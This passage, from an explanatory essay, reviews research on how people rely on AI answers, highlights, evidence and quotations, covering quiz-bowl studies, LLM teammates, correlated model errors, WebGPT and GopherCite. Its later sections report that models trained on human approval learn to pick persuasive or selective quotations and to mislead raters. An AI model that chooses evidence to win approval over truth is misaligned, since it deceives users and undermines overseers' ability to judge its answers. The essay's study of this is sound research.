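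The regression also takes the moment of buzzing as given, so it doesn't capture the harm an aid can do by leading people to answer at a worse point in the question, even if it raises accuracy at every point. The ranking of the aids is less certain for novices than for experts, because the novices' 600 records, about 75 for each combination of aids, are used to estimate nearly 200 coefficients.

### Answering too early

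In Feng and Boyd-Graber's study, novices without the computer's help buzzed much later than experts. With help, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. They answered more questions correctly early on, especially with highlights, but they also buzzed early when the computer's guess was wrong. Experts also answered correctly earlier with help, without becoming significantly more aggressive overall. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

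That is probably right, but the groups differed in more than knowledge. Novices had no opponent, so buzzing early gained them no points, though it did get them through their required twenty questions faster. Experts played against an opponent and answered 66 questions each on average, so they also had more practice with the display.

One question asked for an essay that inspired Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi and whose author had refused to pay a poll tax to support the Mexican-American War. The evidence described Thoreau's refusal to pay the tax and his night in jail, with "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" highlighted. Three experts who saw this evidence correctly answered *Civil Disobedience* before the question was half over. Among experts who didn't see it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through. The excerpt helped because players could match it to the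 clues point by point.

Another question asked who wrote a book first published with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled *Ad Lectorem*. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus. Its excerpt stated that the *Ad Lectorem* preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", as the question implied, but three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the different wording and the distracting "not". So experts can misread good evidence too, at least under time pressure. The computer was right in both examples, so they show how evidence can affect whether people accept a correct answer, but neither shows anyone catching an error.

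Feng and Boyd-Graber did not track where players looked, so they could not tell how much of any improvement came from reading the evidence.

### Choosing the aids for each player

In a follow-up experiment, *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) tested whether a program could learn which aids to show. They recruited 20 experts and 20 crowdworkers and kept the computer's best guess on screen throughout. They added an aid called Autopilot, which turned the guess red when the computer would have buzzed. Earlier correct answers earned more points, with 0.3 for one given halfway through a question and 0.05 for one given at the end.

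Crowdworkers who saw the computer's guess without explanations did much worse than the computer playing alone. They could have copied its answers, but they had no good way to tell when a guess was ready to use. With explanations chosen for them, they did about as well as the computer, though only slightly better than with every aid. Experts with chosen explanations beat both the computer and the experts who had every aid. People who had only the Autopilot signal scored below the computer, so they did not simply follow it.

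After about 60 questions, the program ranked the aids for experts in the same order as in 2019: highlights on the question, then evidence, then the list of alternative guesses. At first it ranked the list highest, perhaps because players needed time to get used to the other aids. The novices in 2019 had answered only about 20 questions each, so some of their apparent lack of expertise may have been a lack of practice with the aids. The new study had too few participants to settle this, since it divided 20 experts and 20 novices among several conditions.

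### Experts and language models

In a study published in May 2026, Gor and colleagues had nine teams of quiz-bowl players play 24 games with 16 AI agents. The 23 players had competed for 3.2 years on average. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best.

The 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI answer come from bonus questions. A team wins a bonus question by answering an interruptible question correctly, and its members can discuss each part. The team first agreed on a guess. It then saw guesses from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. One part asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team guessed nitrogen. One AI also guessed nitrogen, with 87% confidence. The other reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered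 carbon with 93% confidence. The team kept nitrogen as its final answer. Anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could find the AI's error.

Recording the first guess makes it possible to separate what people knew from what the AI teammates added. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% of the time in the end, compared with 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random. The help was clearly valuable. Under-reliance and over-reliance were both rare overall, but the averages conceal large differences that depend on whether an AI had agreed with the team:

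| | Team kept a wrong guess when an AI had the right answer | Team gave up a right guess for a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| An AI agreed with the team's guess | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| No AI agreed with it | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |
| No AI agreed, and the team was confident | 8.3% of 157 | 8.9% of 56 |

When one AI confirmed a wrong guess and the other offered the right answer, teams kept the wrong guess in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Teams that had been confident in their wrong guess kept it in 17 of 21 cases (81%). These conflicts made up about 3% of the opportunities for help, but they accounted for about half of the roughly 39 cases of under-reliance, in which teams missed help from an AI.

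The over-reliance figure is low for a less reassuring reason. In 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right, at least one AI agreed, so the team had little reason to change its mind. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up a correct answer 12.9% of the time. In those open disagreements, being misled was more common than passing up help, the opposite of the overall pattern. This is mostly because teams with a wrong guess usually knew that they were unsure and gave it up readily. For confident teams, the two rates were nearly equal. (The 998 and 666 cases add up to more than the 1,440 decisions, though a first guess cannot be both right and wrong, so the exact percentages call for some caution.)

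Knowledge therefore helps people check an AI answer, but it can also lead them to defend their own. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises similar findings from other fields. Experts tend to discount advice that is better than their own judgement, and novices tend to follow poor advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, more often ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while wrong advice more easily misleads beginners. In the quiz-bowl games, one strong team relied too little on its AI teammates and one weak team relied too much, but a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI.

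Experience with the particular AI systems seems to have helped. When the two AI teammates disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The players knew only the agents' nicknames at first, but they could watch the agents succeed and fail, unlike the people in Jones and colleagues' study who never learned the correct answers.

### Agreement as a reason to believe

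Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Other experiments found similar behaviour. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people almost never changed an answer the AI had matched, and they tended to become more confident in it. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people using AI to diagnose their own symptoms, found that confidence rose when the AI agreed but barely fell when it disagreed. They also processed advice faster when it agreed with them, so they may have examined it less.

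But sticking with a guess that an AI shares is often sensible. The quiz-bowl counts imply at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one AI agreed and the other did not, compared with 31 in which the team and one AI were wrong and the other AI was right. A team that always kept its guess in these cases would have been right about 86% of the time, but its under-reliance rate in the 31 cases would have been 100%. Real teams did better than that rule, since they corrected their guess in 11 of the 31 cases and hardly ever gave up a correct guess that an AI shared. Their 64.5% under-reliance rate may be largely a side effect of following a good rule. Proving bias would require showing that teams gave agreement more weight than it deserved.

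In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them a recommendation from GPT-5.1. Some people also saw separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Agreement between these verdicts did not make the overall recommendation more likely to be right, because the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

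Showing people that the two verdicts agreed raised the rate at which they accepted correct answers (H) from 70.8% to 80.0% and wrong answers (F) from 62.5% to 75.0%. Their discernment was already poor and did not improve (d′ went from about 0.23 to 0.17), but they became more inclined to accept answers (the measure of this tendency went from −0.43 to −0.76, where lower values mean more acceptance). They still made slightly more correct decisions because the model's accuracy was above the break-even point of 58%. Showing disagreement changed almost nothing, so people treated agreement as confirmation but did not treat disagreement as a warning. Nobody had told them that agreement was uninformative in this task, although it is usually informative in ordinary life.

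A single dissenting AI adviser can also help people keep a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people predict strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices, then showed them advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each 70% accurate. In the income task, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer 21% of the time when all three advisers on a panel were wrong, and 60% of the time when one of the three dissented. Each prediction had only two options, so the dissenter always agreed with the person whose answer the majority opposed.

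The same support also led people to keep wrong answers. People who were initially wrong about an income switched to the advisers' correct majority answer 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, but only 46% of the time when one adviser shared their mistake. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The quiz-bowl teams were in a similar position when one AI agreed with them and the other did not. However, Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers disagreed, and advisers probably disagreed more often on hard cases, so the dissent may not explain the whole difference.

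How much agreement is worth depends on whether the sources make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of those claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

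If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, both accept 5%. In tests on 15 open models, where half the claims were false, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Pairing models from different families made little difference.

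Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models are both wrong, picking at random among the wrong options would make them agree a third of the time. One pair of related Llama models agreed 97% of the time, and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. A person's mistakes may overlap less with a model's, but a misleading passage can fool both, as happened with the question about baseball teams. Their agreement then adds no independent support.

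### Which explanations players adopted

Written explanations could have helped quiz-bowl teams recognize a misleading agreement. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each AI explanation, from its length to its use of quotation marks. GPT-4o rated eight of these features, which covered broader qualities such as whether the reasoning was coherent. The researchers then checked how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations the team chose.

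A high rating for understanding the question was the best predictor of a correct answer, predicting correctness 76% of the time. Coherent reasoning did so 72% of the time. Calling every AI answer correct would have been right about 59% of the time. Players' choices of explanation correlated with more superficial features. Quotation marks predicted the chosen explanation 70% of the time, similarity in meaning between the explanation and the question 66%, and shared words 63%, where chance is 50%. These features were poor predictors of whether the answer was right.

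Evidence grounding, or citing specific clues from the question, was the only feature of the explanations that ranked near the top for both correctness and players' choices. It predicted correctness 74% of the time. Its link with players' choices was probably much weaker, because GPT-4o's ratings generally predicted those only 44% to 58% of the time. Some of the ratings may also have been easier for GPT-4o than for a person. A rater that knows the answer can easily see when an explanation is based on a misunderstanding of the question, but a player who needs help may not.

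Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, so these links do not show that quotation marks made players trust an answer. For example, an AI may quote more when a question is easy, or write better explanations when it is confident.

Players also rarely gave an explanation as their reason. One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched recordings of the games and classified 682 decisions in which a team had changed its answer and had a real choice. In 55% of them, the two AI teammates agreed and the team took their shared answer. In another 34%, the team relied on its own knowledge. Teams relied on explanations in 4.4%, or about 30 decisions, and on confidence scores in 1.6%. The decisions based on explanations were right 83% of the time, compared with 55% for those based on confidence scores. Players may have used explanations more often than they mentioned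 them, but these figures don't suggest that explanations drove most of the improvement.

Still, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues, and one exchange shows how that could happen. An AI called Magicarp gave the same guess as the players, with 95% confidence, while another, System 1, gave a different guess with 80% confidence. After reading the explanations, one player trusted System 1 more because it had cited the wording of the question. The team switched, and System 1 was right. The players had already heard the clue, but the citation gave them a specific place to check the answer.

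## Highlighting, and whether the text shown is enough to judge the answer

Highlights helped expert quiz-bowl players more than any other aid, but those players already knew a lot about the questions. People who know less depend on the text beside the answer. That text may lack a fact they need, or they may overlook the part that matters. Highlights can help them notice that part, but can't supply a missing fact and may make an incomplete text look complete.

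### When a fact is missing

Suppose someone asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. A system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film. Vikander was in the film but is Swedish, so the answer is wrong. The paragraph doesn't give her nationality, so a reader who doesn't already know it can't catch the mistake from the text shown.

*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023), the source of this example, points out that developers usually think of evidence as the information a model needs to produce the right answer. A person may need more than that to check the answer, because a model can fill gaps from its training or reach an answer by a shortcut. Evidence is *sufficient* if the reader can use it to work out whether the answer is right. Whether evidence is sufficient therefore depends partly on the reader. For example,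 the paragraph about the film is enough for anyone who knows where Vikander comes from.

Goyal and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each question requires facts from at least two Wikipedia paragraphs, and kept those that needed exactly two. All participants saw the paragraph that contained the correct answer. Goyal and colleagues call the other paragraph, which supplied the connecting fact, the background. One group never saw the background, and another always did. A third group saw it for about half the questions and an irrelevant paragraph on a similar topic for the rest. The fourth group saw the background with the essential sentences highlighted in both paragraphs.

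The answers came from BERT, an early language model, and the researchers used only questions on which it gave the same answer with and without the background, so the groups differed only in what they could read. The results cover 95 people. Each judged seven correct answers and three wrong ones, knowing that the system was right 70% of the time.

People accepted 61% of the wrong answers without the background and 47% with it. They accepted about 88% of the correct answers either way, so discernment (d′) rose from about 0.9 to 1.25. If these rates held, the background would improve decisions however accurate the system was.

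Goyal and colleagues find it worrying that people accepted so many answers they couldn't check, including the correct ones. One participant noticed that some questions asked about two games while the article covered only one, but still chose "certain" because "most of the time, AI made the right prediction". Accepting an answer is reasonable when the system is right 70% of the time and people have nothing else to judge by, but being certain of it is hard to justify. People without the background made the right decision 73% of the time, barely more than the 70% they would have scored by accepting everything. People with the background reached 77%, though this improvement could be due to chance.

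### When the extra text is irrelevant

Irrelevant paragraphs did not have the same effect as the background. With them, people accepted 60% of wrong answers, about the same as with no second paragraph, but only 74% of correct answers. With relevant paragraphs, the same group accepted 53% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. Discernment was about 0.4 with irrelevant paragraphs and 1.4 with relevant ones. Goyal and colleagues included the irrelevant paragraphs partly to test whether extra reading material helps by itself, and they found that it does not.

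Irrelevant text had the opposite effect in González and colleagues' experiment, where it made wrong answers seem plausible. The results may differ because Goyal's participants also had a relevant paragraph. If the second paragraph didn't connect with it, they may have concluded that the answer lacked support, whether or not it was correct.

Some irrelevant paragraphs could still mislead. One question asked which actor first appeared in "The Foretelling", an episode of the British comedy *Blackadder*, and also played Captain Darling in the series. The system answered Rowan Atkinson, but the right answer was Tim McInnerny. The background was a short biography of McInnerny that listed the role of Captain Darling. The irrelevant paragraph, a biography of Atkinson, mentioned *Blackadder* but not Captain Darling, so someone reading quickly could easily think it confirmed the system's answer.

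### Why sufficient text did not settle the matter

Even with both paragraphs, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and adding highlights hardly changed this (46%). The highlights were about as good as highlights can be, because they marked the sentences labelled in HotpotQA as needed to reach the true answer. When the system was wrong, those sentences showed why. However, the groups were small, so a benefit of ten percentage points could have gone undetected.

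Goyal and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to notice an irrelevant paragraph than to find a flaw in the reasoning behind an answer. In the *Blackadder* example, a reader has to find the actors who first appeared in the episode, find the one who played Captain Darling, and notice that the system named someone else. Highlights reduce the searching, but the reader still has to compare that actor with the system's answer.

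The questions had flaws too. One asked about a song in "a 1965 film", though the background showed that the film, *Midnight Cowboy*, came out in 1969 and only the novel in 1965. The system's answer was correct, but a careful reader could have rejected it over the wrong date. Some apparent under-reliance may therefore come from readers noticing errors in the questions.

The background also made people more confident, including when they were wrong. On a five-point scale, average confidence in mistaken judgements rose from 3.55 to 3.89, and it was 3.86 with highlights. A rise this large would happen by chance about 3% of the time, which is above the 1% threshold the researchers used because they ran many tests. Confidence in accurate judgements rose slightly more, from 4.05 to 4.49. Confidence therefore remained a useful sign of accuracy, but people who misread sufficient evidence may be harder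 to correct than people who know they are guessing.

### Marking the sentence and the links

A highlight can mark where an answer comes from, or it can show how the answer is supposed to follow from the text. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for the second kind, which picks the sentence that contains the answer and links phrases in the question to phrases in that sentence that refer to the same thing. For the question "how many seats in university of michigan stadium", it picks "Its official capacity is 107,601" and links the stadium's name to "Its". If X replaces both phrases, the reader only has to decide whether "X's official capacity" answers "how many seats in X".

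Highlighting a single sentence works only when that sentence, read in context, is enough to support the answer. The researchers examined thousands of real Google questions paired with Wikipedia passages. When the passage contained a valid short answer, one sentence in context was enough to explain it 77% of the time. In most of the other cases, the answer depended on several sentences. For a question about where a television series was filmed, for example, the passage named locations throughout, so highlighting one sentence would direct readers to only a fraction of the evidence.

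In the experiment, 354 people judged answers drawn from a pool of 50 correct and 50 wrong ones, each with its passage. Everyone saw the answer marked in the passage. For one group the sentence around it was marked too, and another group also saw the links between the question and the sentence. All of them knew that the system was wrong about half the time. The last column gives overall accuracy:

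| Marked in the passage | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.4% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Answer and its sentence | 92.4% | 53% | 69.7% |
| Answer, sentence and links | 90.6% | 50% | 70.2% |

The improvements are small, and most of the gain in overall accuracy came from marking the sentence. Discernment was about 1.17 with only the answer marked, 1.36 with the sentence and 1.31 with the links. Lamm and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between questions. In that model, the links raised the odds of catching a wrong answer by about 28% but lowered the odds of accepting a correct one by about 22%. These effects cancel out almost exactly, so the links may have made people stricter rather than more perceptive. Marking just the sentence appeared to help people both catch wrong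 answers and accept correct ones, though the evidence was weaker.

People accepted about 71% of the answers overall, although they had learned that half were wrong. Lamm and colleagues call this confirmation bias. People may also have accepted so many because every passage contained a phrase of the right general kind, already marked as the answer, and they had to find a reason to reject it. The wrong answers were ones to which the system had assigned high confidence, so they probably resembled good answers more than an average mistake would.

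The researchers made the highlights by hand. For wrong answers, they worked out what faulty reasoning might have led a system to the answer and marked the passage to match, so that readers could spot the error from a false link. Their best automatic method, even when given the correct answer, found only 61% of the links, and about a third of the links it proposed were wrong. The experiment therefore tested better highlights than automatic methods could produce at the time.

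### Highlights in a model's reasoning

Language models can now add highlights themselves. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instructed models to repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then reason towards an answer, putting matching tags around those facts wherever they appeared in the reasoning. The tags appear on screen as colours, so a reader can trace a number in the solution back to the question. The method also made the models more accurate on most of the 22 tasks tested.

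They tested how it affects people by asking 63 university students to judge answers to arithmetic word problems and questions about a given text. Everything needed to check an answer was on the screen, so the experiment tested highlighting without the problem of missing evidence. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the reasoning with highlights, and others saw the same reasoning without them. All students had at most two minutes for each answer.

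Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer on average, compared with 62 seconds without. Their decisions differed as follows, with d′ and c calculated from the published accuracy figures:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Acceptance tendency (c) | −0.45 | −0.11 |

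The highlights made students more willing to accept answers and seem to have made them slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Students caught 54.8% of the wrong answers with highlights and 72.2% without.

The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from averages over people who differed widely, and the d′ of an average generally differs from the average of each person's d′. The accuracy figures have standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If those describe differences between students, and about half the students were in each group, the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is probably real, but the gain on correct answers could easily be chance.

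The time limit may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a verdict of "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and as a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look more sceptical than they were. The researchers do not report how often students ran out of time.

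The mistakes that students accepted help explain the result. One question asked how many field goals the American football player Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage described kicks of 46 and 19 yards, and then a game-ending kick of 37 yards. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two" instead of three. A reader who checked the highlighted facts would have found both in the passage, and nothing would have prompted them to look for a third kick.

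In other cases the highlights were accurate but the answer was still wrong. In one problem, a fog bank took 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city 85 miles wide. The model correctly set this up as 17 stretches of 241 minutes but gave the product as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, a youth club covered a fifth of the cost of a festival, and the model did not subtract the club's share. Readers could tell from the matching colours that the numbers came from the question, but not whether the model had used them correctly.

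### Do these highlights help overall?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve people's accuracy in practice, because models are usually right much more than half the time. They combined the acceptance rates from their experiment with each model's accuracy on 17 sets of questions, and estimated an average improvement of 3.3 percentage points.

The highlights raised acceptance of correct answers by 5.7 points and of wrong answers by 17.4, so the break-even formula gives an accuracy of 17.4 / (17.4 + 5.7), or about 75%. This claim holds for models that are right more often than that, if the rates stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues estimated losses for all five models on SpartQA, a set of questions about how objects are arranged, where the models were right only 47% to 72% of the time.

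The size of the benefit is less certain, because the highlighting method also improves the model's answers and the estimates include that improvement. On a set of algebra problems called AQUA, one model's accuracy rose from 81% to 96%, and the estimated accuracy of the people checking it rose by 5.8 points. With the model's accuracy held at 81%, the highlights would add only 1.4 points, and at 96% they would add 4.7. A developer could also keep the better answers and hide the highlights, as was done for the students who saw no highlights.

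When the model is right more than about 78% of the time, accepting every answer unread also leads to more right decisions than reading the highlighted reasoning. Highlighted reasoning is therefore better than both plain reasoning and accepting every answer unread only when the model is right between about 75% and 78% of the time.

The highlights look worse if missed errors do more harm than false alarms. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, then at the rates in the experiment, people with highlights would wrongly reject 140 correct answers, compared with 191 for people without them. But they would miss 45 of the 100 errors instead of 28. In this example, the highlights do more harm than good if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating highlights as proof in medicine, law and finance. The time saved is a benefit,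 but some of it may come from students stopping before they had found the mistake.

### Good and bad highlights

Highlights that are good enough can save time without making people less accurate. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers decide whether research abstracts met certain criteria, such as describing a study of older adults, and whether product reviews were about books. No AI system suggested an answer, so the experiment measured how highlights affect reading, but not whether they make people accept advice.

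Other workers had supplied the highlights, and two researchers rated how useful each one was. They then varied the share of documents with useful highlights from none to all. The main experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 people. Even when every highlight was useful, people who saw highlights were not reliably more accurate than those who saw plain text, but they were faster on two of the three tasks. When only a third of the highlights on the product reviews were useful, people became less accurate.

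People sometimes did much worse on abstracts with misleading highlights. The researchers used the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when people miss relevant papers and when they include irrelevant ones. For one criterion, the score was 0.72 without highlights and between 0.18 and 0.55 on abstracts with misleading highlights, depending on how useful the other highlights were. Those abstracts may also have been harder, so the highlights may not account for the whole gap.

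People for whom every highlight was useless often worked faster than people for whom a third were useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to ignore the highlights. This is a concern for systems that are usually right, because their users have less opportunity to learn that a highlight can mislead them. People also made fewer mistakes as they worked through more documents, but only if they had highlights.

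The largest time saving came from a demanding version of the task with six long abstracts on a page, where 83% of the highlights were useful. Median decision time fell 44%, from 23 to 13 seconds, and accuracy stayed about the same. However, only 23% of the people assigned to plain text took on the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. The people who persisted with plain text may have been unusually committed, which makes the comparison less reliable.

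Ramírez and colleagues saw a dependable benefit when about two-thirds or more of the highlights were useful, but three automatic methods produced useful highlights only 18% to 62% of the time. One of these methods was a question-answering model much like the one in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. When the question was whether a paper was about technology for social contact, the model looked for a supporting phrase even if the paper was about something else. A system that must always highlight something will mark the words that best seem to support its answer, and when the answer is wrong, those words are often misleading. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the system should sometimes highlight nothing, or highlight evidence against the answer.

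### Marking what may be false

A system can also highlight the parts of its answer that it rates as uncertain, rather than text that supports the answer. This tends to make people more cautious. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which such highlighting reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. This is the opposite of the pattern in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, but it too may mostly reflect a change in how readily people accept answers.

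*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of showing a *factuality score*, which measures how well part of an answer agrees with a source document. Some designs coloured every part of the answer, from red for low scores to green for high ones. Others coloured only the low-scoring parts or printed the scores as numbers. Each design had two versions, one that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms.

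The two experiments involved 208 employees of the technology company IBM. People preferred the version that coloured every phrase, and their average trust in the AI system rose with it, from 2.6 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. Although about half of the answer in that experiment was false, the rise in trust may have been justified, because participants could see the system pointing out its own errors. The few people who had initially thought the answer accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours.

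Do and colleagues asked only for ratings, so these results do not show whether people caught more mistakes. People in the first experiment found the answer easier to check with every phrase coloured, but there was no reliable improvement in the second. People also rated two of the designs that scored single terms as harder to use than plain text. Everyone saw the plain answer before any of the coloured ones. The researchers either wrote the scores themselves or calculated them by comparing the altered answer with a correct version, which a working system would not have.

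*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a later experiment, did measure decisions, and the highlights performed poorly. It showed 148 IBM employees short biographies by ChatGPT in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article to check. One group saw the plain biography, and others saw the false parts highlighted in orange, the true parts highlighted in blue, the false parts removed, or the false parts rewritten in vaguer terms. Human annotators had labeled the facts, so the highlights were much more reliable than an automatic system's would be.

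| What people saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Plain biography | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% |
| False parts removed | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 90% |

People who saw the false parts highlighted did worse than those who saw them removed or made vague. They also scored lower than people with the plain biography, though that difference could be chance. This is still surprising, since the orange marks showed which statements to reject. People may have taken the marks for emphasis or found them confusing. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study whose participants wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes". The group with orange highlights opened Wikipedia in 37% of cases, compared with 58% for the plain biography. That difference was not reliable either, but some people may have looked at the marks instead of the source.

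Removing the false parts changed the task, because people no longer saw false statements that they might believe. They could reject a statement simply because the biography didn't contain it. The method also depended on knowing which parts were false. An automatic system would miss some errors and remove some true facts, and where it made the wording vague, readers might not notice that anything was missing.

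## Quotations chosen by the system that gives the answer

A reader who distrusts a highlight can look at the text around it, but a quotation comes without that text. If the quotation is verbatim, the reader knows that the words exist, which is some protection against a language model that makes things up. But the system that gave the answer also chose the quotation. If its developers trained it to win people's approval, they also trained it to choose quotations that win approval, and it may leave out the words that would have exposed a mistake.

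### Why developers wanted quotations

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. The model could issue commands to search, follow a link, scroll, or quote an extract from the current page. The program stored each extract with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored extracts.

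Paid raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things such as why some words count as "bad". Researching such a question from scratch is slow, and two raters may do it differently and disagree. Raters could see the extracts, so they only had to judge how well these supported the answer. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make the ratings more accurate and more consistent.

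They used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted rating. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by people using the same browser.

Nakano and colleagues also saw that their method rewards a model for picking references that will persuade the raters, whether or not these represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted whatever a question assumed. When asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

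### How GopherCite learned to quote

A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, presented DeepMind's GopherCite. It gives an answer, the title of a web page and one quotation from that page. While the model writes the quotation, the software permits only words that continue an exact match with the page, so it can't misquote. The training had four steps:

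1. The researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a few answers with quotations and had it write tens of thousands more. Human raters picked out the good ones.
2. They trained Gopher on about 5,000 of the approved answers, mainly to teach it the format.
3. They trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers to predict which answer raters would prefer, and whether they would approve of each one.
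4. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make the model's answers score higher with the reward model.

The researchers then sent new answers to the raters and repeated the process, six times in all.

Raters marked an answer as *plausible* if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could meet only one of these criteria. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible.

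On 115 factual questions people had typed into Google, the best version of GopherCite gave answers that were both supported and plausible 80% of the time. Answers and passages chosen by human annotators scored 83.5%. On 121 questions from the Reddit forum, GopherCite scored 67%. When it declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted ratings, its scores rose to about 90% and 80% respectively. These were good results for 2022, but they measure what raters approved of, and Menick and colleagues did not test whether a quotation helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

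Menick and colleagues gave the reward model only the quotation, not the whole page, so that it would have the same information as the people whose ratings it predicted. A quotation that stopped just before an important qualification could therefore score as well as one that left out nothing important.

### False answers with real quotations

Menick and colleagues also tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

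Overall, 59.3% of its answers to these questions passed both tests. But when raters saw the answers without quotations and compared them with reference answers, they judged only 22.4% to be true. The original Gopher, which quoted nothing, scored 31.0%, partly because it gave uninformative replies more often.

Requiring the system to quote causes part of the problem. Menick and colleagues point out that if no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, a system that answers truthfully has nothing to quote. They also warn that a system can quote selectively, such as by citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. A reader can't discover the missing studies from the quotation, however carefully they examine it.

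Training a model on human approval can also make its wrong answers harder for people to catch, according to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

An answer can be wrong even when its quotations are verbatim. In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a study of what software can infer from public records, four language models each gave between 97 and 397 answers for which every quotation was verbatim. Only 49% to 73% of those answers were right. The models write the answer and the quotation together, and nothing ensures that the answer follows from the quotation.

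### Quotations for both answers

One possible remedy is to show people the best quotations for a rival answer as well. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, using questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had a right and a wrong option. Professional writers who had read the story defended one option in up to 500 characters and backed it with one to three extracts. Each time a judge chose the option they had defended, they earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, so they had good reason to defend wrong answers well.

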